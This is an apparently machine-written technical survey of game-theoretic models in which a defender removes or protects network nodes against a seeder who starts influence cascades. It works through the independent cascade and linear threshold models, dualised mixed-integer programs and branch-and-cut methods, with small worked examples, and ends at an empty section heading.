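# Stackelberg and interdiction games between cascade seeders and network defenders

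## Cascades, seeders and defenders: how the game is set up

A seeder-defender game is a mathematical model of a contest between two players over a network. The defender has a limited budget for protecting parts of the network. The seeder picks a few nodes to infect directly, and the infection then spreads along the edges on its own. The seeder tries to maximize the number of nodes infected at the end, and the defender tries to minimize it. "Infection" can stand for a rumour on a social network, malware, a failure that runs through a power grid, support for an insurgency among local leaders, or a malicious instruction that one AI agent passes to the next.

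Usually the defender has to act first, and the seeder can see what the defender did. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. If the game is also zero-sum, so that one player's gain equals the other's loss, and the leader's move disables options that the follower would have used, it is an interdiction game. Most work on interdiction is not about infection. *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (2026) lists shortest paths and maximum flows among the classical targets. The roles vary from paper to paper. The defender leads in that paper, but in the basic game of *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024), the attacker leads by disabling parts of a network and the defender does as well as possible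 with what is left.

### How a cascade runs

The seeder's side of the game comes from marketing. Domingos and Richardson asked which customers a company should give free samples to if it wants word of mouth to spread its product. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos turned this into a precise optimisation problem in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2015), an expanded version of conference papers from 2003 and 2005. They analysed it under two models of a cascade, the process by which infected nodes infect others. Researchers studying defence adopted both models. In both, the network is a set of nodes joined by directed edges, time runs in steps, and an infected node stays infected. The seeds are infected at step 0, and the cascade ends when a step brings no new infection.

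Under the independent cascade model, each newly infected node has one chance to infect each neighbour that is still healthy. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability for the edge between them, regardless of earlier events.

Suppose a seed A has edges to B and C, B and C each have an edge to D, and every edge transmits independently with probability 1/2. B and C are each infected with probability 1/2. The infection reaches D through B with probability 1/4 and through C with probability 1/4, so D stays uninfected with probability (3/4)² = 9/16 and is infected with probability 7/16. The spread, meaning the expected number of infected nodes when the cascade ends, including the seed, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 7/16, or about 2.44.

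In the linear threshold model, each edge has a weight, and the weights of the edges into any one node sum to at most 1. Each node has a random threshold between 0 and 1 and becomes infected once the total weight of its infected neighbours reaches that threshold. If every edge in the same four-node network has weight 1/2, B and C again become infected with probability 1/2 each. If exactly one of them is infected (probability 1/2), D becomes infected half the time. If both are infected (probability 1/4), the weight on D is 1 and D is certain to become infected. D's overall probability of infection is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the spread is 2.5. The result differs from the first model only when B and C are both infected, because their combined weight always infects D, whereas two independent attempts can both fail.

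A real person or machine presumably has a definite breaking point, but the modeller does not know it, which is partly why Kempe and colleagues draw thresholds at random. They also do so because, with fixed thresholds, finding a seed set that comes within any useful factor of the best one is NP-hard. No efficient method for this exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Computing the spread

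The spread on a four-node network can be computed by hand in a minute, but nobody knows a fast exact method for large networks with many overlapping routes. Chen, Wang and Wang (2010), in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks*, proved that computing exact spread under independent cascade is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of counting problems with no known fast algorithm. The proof sets every edge's probability to 1/2 and compares the spread from a node s before and after an extra node is attached to some target t by an edge that always transmits. The increase is exactly the probability that the infection reaches t. This probability determines how many subgraphs contain a path from s to t, and counting those subgraphs was already known to be #P-hard.

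Chen, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *Scalable Influence Maximization in Social Networks under the Linear Threshold Model*, proved the same for linear threshold, even with a single seed. They also showed that the calculation is easy if the network has no directed cycles. One pass through the nodes in order is then enough, because each node's infection probability is the sum, over its incoming edges, of the neighbour's infection probability times the edge weight. For D above, this is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2.

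For general networks, researchers estimate the spread by simulating the cascade many times and averaging the final counts. Kempe and colleagues show that, on a network of n nodes, a number of runs proportional to (n²/ε²) ln(1/δ) puts the average within a factor 1 ± ε of the true spread with probability at least 1 − δ. This is feasible in theory but slow in practice. In 2010, Chen, Wang and Wang reported that even improved versions of the standard method needed hours to choose 50 seeds in a network of 15,000 nodes. A defender who wants to compare many possible protections has to repeat the seed selection for each one, because each has its own most damaging seed set.

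What helps the seeder is that spread has diminishing returns. In technical terms it is submodular in the seed set: for any seed set S contained in a larger set T, and any node v outside T,

$$\text{spread}(S \cup \{v\}) - \text{spread}(S) \;\ge\; \text{spread}(T \cup \{v\}) - \text{spread}(T).$$

In the four-node network under independent cascade, seeding only B yields a spread of 1.5. Adding B when A is already a seed raises the spread by only about 0.69, because A might have infected B and D anyway.

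Kempe and colleagues prove submodularity for both models by moving all the chance events to the beginning. For independent cascade, they flip the coin for every edge in advance and call an edge live if it would transmit. The infected nodes are those that a path of live edges connects to a seed. For one fixed outcome of the coins, a new seed adds the nodes that it reaches and the old seeds do not, and having more old seeds can only reduce the number of such nodes. Averaging over all outcomes preserves these diminishing returns. For linear threshold, an equivalent random process makes at most one of each node's incoming edges live, choosing each edge with probability equal to its weight, and the rest of the argument is the same.

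Finding the best seed set is NP-hard under both models. But because the spread is submodular, a greedy procedure that repeatedly adds the node that increases the spread most achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or roughly 63 per cent (minus a small allowance for simulation error). A seeder with modest computing power can therefore do a large part of the worst possible damage, so the defender should not rely on the difficulty of the seeder's problem for protection.

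### What the defender can do

Node removal takes a node out of the cascade, so that it can neither catch the infection nor pass it on. *Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a blocked node by setting the probability on every edge into it to zero. The outgoing edges can stay as they are, because a node that cannot be infected has nothing to transmit unless it is a seed. In a game, the seeder chooses after the defender, so the rules must bar it from seeding blocked nodes. *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a separate constraint for this. In practice, removal might mean suspending an account or disconnecting a computer from the internet. Both have a cost, which is why the defender has a budget.

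Edge blocking cuts a connection and leaves the nodes at both ends in place, as a firewall rule between two machines does.

Seed denial is weaker than node removal because it stops the seeder from starting at a node, but the node can still catch the infection from its neighbours. An example is an administrator's account that no outsider can break into but that still trusts files from colleagues. Tanınmış and Sinnl (2021), in *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games*, study the general form, in which the leader makes some items unavailable and the follower maximises a submodular function over the rest. They name influence maximisation, the seeder's problem, as one case. Seed denial only shortens the list of nodes the seeder may choose from. It doesn't change the network or the spread from any given seed set, whereas removing a node changes the spread function itself.

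The defender can also start a rival cascade, for instance a correction that competes with a rumour. In *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-based Domains*, Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe model counterinsurgency in Afghanistan this way. Each side picks a few local leaders to win over, and those leaders influence others through an independent cascade. A leader already on one side stays there. If both sides reach an uncommitted leader at the same step, or both pick the same leader at the start, each side wins that leader with probability 1/2. The attacker's payoff is the expected number of leaders on its side, and the defender's is the negative of that.

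### Who moves when

Three orders of play occur in this literature, and they lead to different mathematical problems even on the same network.

The defender may move first, and the seeder sees that move before responding. In games of this kind, the leader has to build the follower's best response into its own optimisation, as *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) notes. Both sides may instead choose at once, as in the model of Tsai and colleagues. The natural solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone, and it often requires each side to randomise. The defender may also move second, when the infection has already begun and the seeds are known. Some games combine these orders. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* mentions a defender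 who vaccinates some nodes before the attack and quarantines others after it.

The right choice depends on what the seeder can find out. Someone who probes a network before attacking it can often tell which machines are offline or which accounts no longer exist. A modeller who is unsure has reason to assume that the seeder sees everything. If the defender picks one protection without randomising, the worst damage that a fully informed seeder could do is an upper limit on the damage from any seeder with the same budget and less information. This limit may be pessimistic, and a defender who can keep secrets may be able to do better by randomising.

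For node removal with the defender first and observed, the basic problem is

$$\min_{D \subseteq V,\; |D| \le k_D} \;\; \max_{S \subseteq V \setminus D,\; |S| \le k_A} \;\; \text{spread}(S \mid D).$$

Here V is the set of nodes, D the set that the defender removes, S the seed set, and k_D and k_A the defender's and seeder's budgets. Spread(S | D) is the spread from S in the network that remains after the removals. The inner maximum is the spread from the seeder's best response to a given D, and the outer minimum selects the D that makes this spread smallest. Jia and colleagues state the problem in this form. The other protections need only small changes. For edge blocking, D is a set of edges and the seeder can choose any node. For seed denial, the spread from a given S no longer depends on D, but D still limits which nodes the seeder can choose. Budgets can also weight nodes unequally, so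 that a well-guarded server uses more of the seeder's budget than a poorly guarded laptop.

Stackelberg games generally need a rule for how the follower breaks ties. The strong convention assumes that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one best for the leader, and the weak convention assumes it picks the one worst for the leader. Jia and colleagues adopt the strong convention. The choice makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because responses that give the seeder the same payoff also give the defender the same payoff.

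### Why known seeds make a different problem

Many papers study the defender's problem with the seeds already given. In *Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start with a network and a known seed set, and look for the nodes whose removal, within a budget, reduces the spread most. In their small example, removing one well-placed node cuts a single seed's spread from 7.66 to 3.

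The formula for this problem has the outer minimum but no inner maximum, because the seeds are given. The defender can concentrate on the routes that lead out of the seeds, and with a large enough budget can remove all their neighbours and stop the infection from spreading any further. These strategies don't carry over to a seeder who has yet to choose, because removing the nodes around one set of seeds may do nothing against another, and a seeder who can see which nodes were removed will start elsewhere. For this reason, Jia and colleagues call the known-seed setting "fundamentally different" from their own.

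Xie and colleagues prove that the known-seed problem is still NP-hard, and they show that protection lacks the diminishing returns that seeding has. In their example, after the defender has removed one node, removing a second prevents one more infection. If the defender has also removed a third node, removing the second prevents 4.66. The second and third nodes are alternative routes into the same part of the network, so removing one achieves little while the other remains. The greedy method that works well for a seeder therefore loses its usual guarantee when a defender uses it to choose removals.

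### An eleven-node example

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how the observed game differs from the known-seed problem. The network has two groups with no links between them. One is six nodes that are all linked to one another, and the other is a star with a centre linked to four leaves. Infection always passes along a link, in either direction. The defender removes one node, then the seeder sees which one and infects one of the remaining nodes. The table gives the number of infected nodes, assuming the seeder picks the best starting point within each group.

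| The defender removes | Seeder starts among the six | Seeder starts in the star | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| one of the six | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| the star's centre | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| a leaf of the star | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The defender's best move is to remove any one of the six. This saves only the removed node, because the other five remain linked to one another, and the worst case is then 5 infected, whether the seeder starts among those five or in the star. Removing the centre of the star instead would leave four isolated leaves, and an infection that started at one of them would not spread. But a seeder who saw that the centre was gone would start among the six and infect all of them.

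If the defender had known that the infection would begin at a leaf of the star, removing the centre would have been right, leaving 1 node infected instead of 5. The best removal differs between the two cases even though the network and the budget are the same.

The kind of protection matters as well. Blocking a single link leaves the worst case at 6, because the six nodes stay connected by other routes. A rival cascade lowers it to 5 under the tie rule of Tsai and colleagues. The defender starts the rival among the six, where the seeder would expect to win only 3 nodes, so the seeder starts at the star instead and takes 5. Denying the seeder one of the six as a starting point leaves the worst case at 6, because starting at any of the other five still infects the whole group, including the denied node. The defender would have to deny all six to match the effect of one removal.

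## Protecting nodes before the seeder moves

A defender of a real network faces the same choice as in the eleven-node example, but cannot try every removal against every seed set. To make the problem manageable, Jia and colleagues count only the seeds and their immediate neighbours instead of the true spread, and look for the removals that keep this count as low as possible.

The goal is to find a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of the set of nodes the defender removes and a plan for the seeder's response to every possible removal. The plan must give a best response even to removals the defender doesn't choose, because the defender decides by comparing the outcomes of all the options. "Strong" refers to the tie-breaking convention, which matters only when the payoff is a substitute for the true spread. Two seed sets can then score equally on the substitute but do very different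 damage.

### Counting seeds and their neighbours

A seed dominates itself and every node it is linked to. Jia and colleagues replace the spread of a seed set with the number of nodes it dominates in the network that remains after the removals. Let x_i be 1 if the defender removes node i and 0 otherwise, let y_i be 1 if the seeder seeds node i and 0 otherwise, and let N[i] stand for node i together with its neighbours. The damage is then

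$$F(x,y)=\sum_i (1-x_i)\,\min\Big\{1,\ \sum_{j\in N[i]} y_j\Big\}.$$

Taking the minimum with 1 prevents a node from being counted more than once when several of its neighbours are seeds, and the factor 1 − x_i excludes removed nodes.

This substitution overestimates the spread by treating every neighbour of a seed as infected, even if the edge between them transmits only one time in ten. It also underestimates the spread by ignoring everything after the first step of the cascade. Jia and colleagues don't claim any formal bound on the result and rely on experiments to justify it.

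For a fixed defence, the seeder now wants the k_A nodes that together dominate the most others. That is still NP-hard, but it fits into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can often solve such programs at moderate sizes. A variable t_i for each node records whether a seed reaches it:

$$\max_{y,t}\ \sum_i (1-x_i)\,t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i \le \sum_{j\in N[i]} y_j,\quad y_i \le 1-x_i,\quad \sum_i y_i \le k_A,\quad 0\le t_i\le 1,\quad y_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

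The first constraint forces t_i to be 0 unless node i or one of its neighbours is a seed, and the second prevents the seeder from choosing removed nodes as seeds. The program does not require simulation.

### Constraint generation

With a list of every possible attack, the defender could search for the removals that minimize the worst-case cascade. But with 65 nodes and 5 seeds, the list has about 8.3 million attacks, and each adds its own variables to the defender's program. Constraint generation avoids the full list by starting with a few attacks and adding another only if it would cause a larger cascade than the defender's current solution accounts for.

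In each round, the defender's program first finds the best removals against the attacks listed so far. The resulting damage is a lower bound on the true optimum, because the seeder may have better attacks that are not on the list yet. The seeder's program then computes the best response to those removals. The damage from that response is an upper bound, because the defender can limit the damage to that amount by choosing these removals. The new attack joins the list, and the process repeats until the two bounds meet.

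On the eleven-node network, with one removal and one seed, the procedure needs to consider only two of the eleven possible seeds. Against no defence, the seeder's best attack is to seed one of the six fully linked nodes, say a, for a damage of 6. The defender's program includes only this attack at first, and removing a reduces its damage to 0, so the lower bound is 0. The seeder's best response to the removal of a does a damage of 5, for instance from the star's centre, so the upper bound is 5. Once the program includes both attacks, no removal brings the worse of the two below 5. The lower bound therefore rises to 5, which equals the upper bound, so removing a is optimal.

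Jia and colleagues shrink the defender's program further by fixing the damage at zero for every node that a listed attack does not reach. But a node that was absent when the seeder's program computed the attack may be next to a seed, and it becomes reachable again if the defender's next plan leaves it in place. If the program still treats that node as unreachable, the lower bound is too low and may never meet the upper bound.

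Despite this reduction, the defender's program grows with every round, and Jia and colleagues report that the method fails even on networks of moderate size.

### One program for the defender

Their faster method gets rid of the inner maximum altogether. First they relax the seeder's program by letting it place fractions of seeds, so that y_i can be any number between 0 and 1. What remains is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value and the opposite direction. The seeder's maximum becomes a minimum over a set of prices. Since the defender is also minimising, the two problems merge into one:

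$$\min_{x,\lambda,q,\alpha,\gamma}\ k_A\lambda+\sum_i (1-x_i)\,q_i+\sum_i\gamma_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \lambda+q_i\ \ge \sum_{j\in N[i]}\alpha_j,\qquad \alpha_i+\gamma_i\ \ge\ 1-x_i,\qquad \sum_i x_i\le k_D,$$

with each x_i equal to 0 or 1 and all the prices non-negative. (The published version carries one more set of prices, which is redundant.)

The variables α_i, γ_i, λ and q_i bound the damage without knowing the attack. Each node still in the network accounts for one unit of possible damage. The program assigns α_i of that unit to whichever seed reaches the node and counts γ_i regardless of the attack. Each seed has an allowance of λ, plus q_i if it is placed at node i. The first constraint requires a seed's allowance to cover the α values of all the nodes it dominates. No attack with k_A seeds can then do more damage than the program's objective value, and the defender picks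 the removals that make this value as small as possible. The factor 1 − x_i drops q_i at removed nodes, where the seeder cannot place a seed.

The product of x_i and q_i is not linear, so Jia and colleagues replace (1 − x_i)q_i with a new variable. They add constraints that use a large constant M to force this variable to equal q_i if node i stays and 0 if the defender removes it. The result is a single mixed-integer program whose number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

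Similar versions of both methods were used earlier in shortest-path interdiction, where the leader slows travel on some roads and the follower then takes the fastest route. According to *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026), Israeli and Wood (2002) dualised the follower's problem and also gave a method that generates the follower's paths as needed. Dualising is exact there because finding a shortest path is a linear program. Seeds must be chosen whole, so the seeder's problem has to be relaxed to a linear program first, and the relaxation can overstate what the seeder can do.

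Allowing fractional seeds causes no overstatement when there is a single seed, because splitting it only averages over whole-seed placements. With more seeds, fractions can avoid overlaps that whole seeds can't. For example, the Petersen graph has ten nodes with three neighbours each, and any two unlinked nodes share exactly one neighbour. Two whole seeds dominate at most 7 nodes, but a fifth of a seed on each of the ten nodes uses the same budget and counts as dominating 8.

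A standard result on covering problems limits the relaxation's overstatement to a factor of 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58. The gap was much smaller when Jia and colleagues compared the relaxed and exact values for 10 to 60 seeds on two real networks, apparently without any removals. The largest difference was 0.26% (784 against 782 nodes). So the relaxation seems a minor source of error, at least in networks like these, and replacing spread with domination deserves more suspicion.

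The program is easy to extend so that it weights nodes by importance and lets the defender split one budget between removing nodes and blocking edges at different costs. Jia and colleagues test the weights but report no experiment with edge blocking.

### Pruning by degree

The single program still has one yes-or-no decision per node, which is too many for a large network. The last method therefore ranks all nodes by degree (their number of links) and considers only a certain number from the top for removal. If the program's solution leaves part of the budget unused, the method uses the rest to remove the highest-ranked nodes still in place.

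A longer candidate list can only improve the program's optimum, but it also takes longer to solve. If the list is exactly as long as the budget, there is nothing to optimise, and the method removes the nodes with the most links.

### How well the defences worked

Jia and colleagues first compared the single program with constraint generation on random graphs of 15 to 65 nodes, where each pair is linked with probability 0.1. Both sides had a budget of 5. They averaged run times over 50 graphs of each size and damage over 25. The single program came close to the exact optimum and was considerably faster than constraint generation. It stayed faster even when they let constraint generation stop early, with its bounds still 1, 2 or 3 nodes apart.

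The next tests used three kinds of 64-node graph. The Erdős–Rényi model places links at random, as before. The Watts–Strogatz model starts with a ring of locally linked nodes and rewires some links. The Barabási–Albert model adds nodes one at a time and tends to attach them to nodes that already have many links, which produces a few large hubs. One seeder maximised domination, the quantity the defence was built to limit. Another maximised the actual spread under the independent cascade or linear threshold model. Jia and colleagues compared their defence with removing nodes at random and with removing the most important nodes first, ranked by degree, PageRank, the number of shortest paths through a node, or the spread from that node alone.

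Their program gave the best results overall, but on the Barabási–Albert graphs the simple importance rules did about as well. Jia and colleagues suggest that these graphs have a few high-degree nodes that any such rule will find. A defender whose network is dominated by a few hubs may therefore gain little from the optimisation.

The experiments on real networks compared the pruned method only with the degree rule. Email-Eu-Core, built from the email of a European research institution, has 1,005 nodes and 25,571 edges. Hamsterster, the friendship network of a website for hamster owners, has 1,858 nodes and 12,534 edges. The other networks were samples of up to 4,300 nodes from the Enron email archive and from Facebook. The pruned method was generally better than the degree rule. PageRank and the other importance rules were not tested at this size, although PageRank had done well against the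 domination-maximising seeder on the small graphs.

The clearest numbers come from Hamsterster, with 400 removals, 30 seeds and, for the spread, a transmission probability of 0.4 per edge.

| Candidates for removal | Run time (seconds) | Spread achieved by the influence maximiser | Nodes dominated by the domination maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.4 | 188.7 | 210 |
| 500 | 12.8 | 153.7 | 194 |
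| 550 | 17.4 | 146.8 | 175 |
| 600 | 131.0 | 138.4 | 164 |
| 639 | 589.0 | 133.1 | 155 |

The first row has 400 candidates for 400 removals, so it is equivalent to the degree rule. Widening the list to 639 candidates cut the influence maximiser's spread by 29 per cent but made the computation about 80 times longer. Most of that reduction came with 550 candidates, which brought the spread down to 146.8 in under 20 seconds. The solver did not finish in reasonable time when the list exceeded a certain length.

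I would not read too much into the exact size of the improvement.

The budget removes more than a fifth of all accounts, which few platforms would accept. The influence maximiser picks its seeds greedily, so the true worst case may be somewhat higher than the table shows. The degree ranking is also fixed at the start, and recounting links after each removal would make it a tougher comparison. Still, the defence was designed against domination and also limited a seeder who maximised actual spread, which is some evidence for the substitution on networks of this kind.

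### Where counting neighbours fails

A small network shows how the substitution can go wrong. It has two separate parts, a path of 20 nodes and a star of 10 nodes (a centre with nine leaves). Infection always passes along a link, and each side has a budget of one.

A seed on the path dominates at most 3 nodes, itself and one neighbour on each side. The star's centre dominates all 10 nodes of the star. A defender who wants to minimise the largest number of nodes a seed can dominate therefore removes the centre, which lowers that number from 10 to 3. But the seeder then starts anywhere on the path and infects all 20 of its nodes.

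| The defender removes | Worst case by domination | Nodes actually infected |
|---|---|---|
| the star's centre | 3 | 20 |
| a middle node of the path | 10 | 10 |

Removing a middle node of the path splits it into pieces of 9 and 10, so the seeder can infect at most 10 nodes. The substitution therefore doubles the damage in this example. With nine such stars, a path of 109 nodes and nine removals, a defender who counts domination removes all nine centres and leaves the whole path open, so the seeder can infect all 109 of its nodes. Nine evenly spaced removals on the path would have cut it into ten pieces of 10 nodes and limited the damage to 10. The ratio between the two damage figures grows without limit as the number of stars and the length of the path increase.

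The failure depends on how easily the infection spreads. If each link in the first example transmits with probability p = 0.5, the best seed on the path reaches about 3 nodes on average, while the star's centre reaches 5.5. Removing the centre is then the right choice, and it stays right until p is about 0.81. The substitution is most dangerous for highly contagious cascades on networks with long chains. The social networks in the experiments have many hubs and short routes, so their results provide little evidence about such cases.

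### Later work

Much recent research on blocking misinformation assumes that the seeds are known. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization*, take the harmful seeds as given and choose seeds for a rival cascade that must work before a deadline. *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) studies which users to warn in advance about misinformation, and its model includes node removal against a given seed set as a special case. Moug and Shen (2025), in *Stochastic bilevel interdiction for fake news control in online social networks*, allow for interventions that fail, such as a warning label that a reader ignores. They test their method on a network of 23,505 nodes, far more than Jia and colleagues handled, but they also assume that the malicious accounts are known from the start.

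Games in which the defender protects nodes before the seeder chooses are older than these papers might suggest. Moug and Shen credit Hemmati and colleagues (2014) with a version that has fixed thresholds. Tanınmış Ersüs (2020), in *Leader-Follower Games for Influence Spread in Social Networks*, keeps the full linear threshold cascade and estimates the spread from a sample of random outcomes, so the estimate includes influence that travels beyond the seeds' immediate neighbours. This makes the seeder's problem harder, and much of the thesis develops heuristics for the defender and checks them against complete enumeration on small networks. Tanınmış and Sinnl instead use the diminishing returns of the seeder's payoff to find exact solutions.

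The closest recent advance, *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints*, gives a formal guarantee for a game in which a seeder-like attacker picks nodes and gains the weight of all edges attached to the unprotected ones. The defender randomises, and the attacker sees the probabilities. The attacker's problem is again NP-hard, so there is no tractable exact dual. The paper shows that the defender can instead minimise a substitute for the attacker's best payoff, provided the substitute always stays within constant factors of it. Those factors then bound how far the defence is from optimal. With such a substitute, the paper computes in polynomial time a defence that allows at most twice the optimal damage. Domination cannot serve as the substitute for spread, because the long paths above show that it does not stay within constant factors of it. The guarantee also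 does not transfer to cascades, because the attack in this game reaches only the edges attached to the chosen nodes.

Other measures used in place of the spread can have the same weakness as domination. *Network node immunization* (2026) concerns an infection that nodes recover from and can catch again, with no strategic seeder. It evaluates removals by how far they lower the largest eigenvalue of the network's link matrix, which indicates how easily such an infection persists. That eigenvalue is 3 for the star and just under 2 for the path, so this criterion also removes the star's centre.

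Message passing follows the cascade beyond the first neighbours without simulating the whole network. For each pair of linked nodes i and j, it calculates the probability that i catches the infection from someone other than j, and it updates these probabilities until they are consistent with one another. Leaving out j prevents the method from counting an infection that j passed to i as a risk to j. The result is exact on networks without loops, including the path and star, where it would show that removing the centre leaves 20 nodes infected. On networks with many triangles, the method overestimates outbreaks because a node's own infection can return to it around a loop and be counted as a new exposure. In *Message passing for epidemiological interventions on networks with loops*, Weis, Hébert-Dufresne and Young (2025) reduce this error by treating a small neighbourhood of each node as a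 unit, and they find that small neighbourhoods are often enough. Their method evaluates a given set of removals and seeds, so a defender would still have to search over removals and find the seeder's best response to each.

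## Exact solution with cutting planes

Jia and colleagues made the defender's problem manageable by not using the true spread. This isn't necessary when the defender only denies seeds, because denial leaves the spread from any given seed set unchanged and so preserves its diminishing returns. Tanınmış and Sinnl use this property to find a provably best defence. Their method works for any payoff that has diminishing returns and never falls when the seeder adds a seed.

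### One inequality per seed set

Let x_i be 1 if the defender denies node i and 0 otherwise. Let z(S) be the payoff from a seed set S, with z = 0 for no seeds, and let w be the seeder's result. The defender wants w to be small, but w cannot be lower than what the seeder can still obtain. Every seed set S within the seeder's budget therefore gives a linear inequality:

$$w \;\ge\; z(S)-\sum_{i\in S} z(\{i\})\,x_i .$$

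Such an inequality is a cut, because it cuts off values of w that are too low for the chosen defence.

To derive the cut, suppose the defender denies some of the nodes in S. The seeder can still use the rest, S′. Putting the denied nodes back would raise the payoff from z(S′) to z(S). Because of diminishing returns, each denied node i would add at most its stand-alone value z({i}). So z(S′) is at least z(S) minus the stand-alone values of the denied nodes, which is the right-hand side of the cut. The seeder's best response is at least as good as S′, so w must satisfy the inequality.

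If the defence misses S completely, the cut gives the full value z(S). The seeder's best response is always a set that the defence misses completely, so the complete list of cuts gives the exact value of w for every defence. This removes the inner maximum and leaves an ordinary mixed-integer program. Each attack adds one inequality but, unlike in the constraint generation described earlier, no new variables.

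The basic cut subtracts too much when seeds overlap. If A and B reach many of the same nodes, denying B costs the seeder much less than B's stand-alone value. Tanınmış and Sinnl therefore put the nodes of S in some order i₁, …, i_T and subtract only what each one adds to those before it:

$$w \;\ge\; z(S)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z(\{i_1,\dots,i_t\})-z(\{i_1,\dots,i_{t-1}\})\Big]\,x_{i_t}.$$

This is still valid because, if the seeder adds the surviving nodes in the same order, each has no more nodes before it than it had in S, so it adds at least as much as before. The improved bound is never lower than the basic one, since no node can add more than its stand-alone value. Any order gives a valid cut, but starting with the most valuable node worked best in preliminary tests.

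### An example with three seeds

Suppose seed A covers items 1, 2 and 3, seed B covers 3 and 4, and seed C covers 5. The seeder picks two seeds and scores one point for every item covered. The defender may forbid one seed.

A and B have stand-alone values of 3 and 2 and together cover four items, so the basic cut is w ≥ 4 − 3x_A − 2x_B. But B adds only item 4 to what A covers, so the improved cut is w ≥ 4 − 3x_A − x_B. The pairs {B, C} and {A, C} have no overlap, so their basic and improved cuts are the same, w ≥ 3 − 2x_B − x_C and w ≥ 4 − 3x_A − x_C respectively.

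| The defender forbids | Bound from {A, B} | Bound from {B, C} | Bound from {A, C} | Largest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The defender should forbid A, which leaves the seeder with B and C and a score of 3.

The improved cut also shortens the search. With only the cuts from {A, B} and {B, C}, no choice brings w below 3, and forbidding A achieves 3, so the defender can stop. With the basic cut for {A, B} instead, forbidding B would seem to bring w down to 2. The defender would then have to work out the seeder's response, find that {A, C} scores 4, and add the third cut to rule this option out.

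### Branch-and-cut

Larger problems have too many cuts to list. For example, a seeder who picks 10 of 100 nodes has about 17 trillion possible sets. Branch-and-cut instead starts with few cuts or none and adds more as it searches a tree of partial decisions.

The solver first lets each x_i take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on w. If the solution violates a cut that is not yet in the program, the solver adds the cut and solves again. If some x_i is still a fraction, the solver branches by creating one subproblem in which the defender denies node i and another in which the defender does not. It discards a subproblem as soon as its lower bound is no better than the value of the best defence found so far.

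In the example, the three cuts allow a fractional solution that denies 0.6 of A and 0.4 of B, with w = 2.2. The solver can branch on A. If the defender denies A, w is 3. Otherwise, the best fractional choice is to deny half of B and half of C, which gives w = 3.5. No defence in the second branch can beat 3, so the solver drops that branch without examining B and C separately.

Whenever the solver reaches a defence with no fractional values, it has to check whether any available seed set scores more than w. This is the seeder's own NP-hard problem, and solving it exactly every time would be slow, so Tanınmış and Sinnl run the greedy method first. If the greedy set scores more than w, it supplies a violated cut. Otherwise, they search exactly for a set that does, and if none exists, the defence becomes the new best one. For fractional solutions they use only greedy methods, because missing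 a cut there slows the solver but can't make the final answer wrong.

Rules about dominated nodes also shrink the search. If seed i covers everything that seed j covers and both cost the same to use and to deny, the defender can ignore any plan that denies j and leaves i available.

### How large a problem it can solve

Tanınmış and Sinnl tested the method on a coverage game in which a rival blocks some sites, and a firm then opens facilities at others to reach as many valuable customers as possible. They placed 50 to 100 customers at random in a square and allowed a facility at each customer's location. The firm could open facilities at 10 per cent of the sites, and the rival could block 10 or 20 per cent.

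The best version of the method solved all but 4 of the 108 instances within an hour each. For the other four, the gap between the best defence found and the proven lower bound was at most 3 per cent. A leading general-purpose solver for two-level problems solved none of them, and its gap after an hour was at least 54 per cent. In one series of runs, replacing the basic cut with the improved one raised the share of solved instances from 56 to 73 per cent. Adding lifted cuts, which take account of better seeds outside S, and then the dominance rules raised it to 93 per cent.

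Run time increases sharply with the defender's budget. With 100 sites and the smallest coverage radius, the method took 38 seconds on average when the defender could block 10 sites and about 42 minutes when it could block 20.

In a second game, which is closer to infection, each item the follower selects activates each of its linked targets independently with a certain probability. This is an independent cascade that stops after one step. The results were weaker here. The version that did best on coverage solved 74 per cent of the instances in an hour, with gaps of up to 24 per cent on the rest. It took only a few seconds with 20 items but often ran out of time with 50 or 100. The dominance rules hardly helped, because in these random networks one item rarely reaches everything that another does.

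Tanınmış and Sinnl don't test their method on a full cascade, but one can rewrite seed denial against such a cascade as their coverage game. If the defender fixes a sample of coin-flip outcomes for the edges, each pair of a node and an outcome is a customer, and a seed covers the pair if it reaches that node in that outcome. The obstacle is the number of customers, since a network of 100 nodes with 50 sampled outcomes has 5,000, and the coverage tests had at most 100.

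### Why the cuts fail for node removal

The derivation assumes that the defender's move does not change the value of the remaining seeds, which is guaranteed under denial but not under removal.

In the eleven-node network, the cut for a single seed b among the six fully linked nodes is w ≥ 6 − 6x_b. The cut correctly gives a damage of 6 if the defender denies another of the six. But if the defender removes that node instead, b infects only 5 nodes while the cut still gives 6, so a solver that used the cut would not account for the benefit of the removal.

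### Node removal with sampled scenarios

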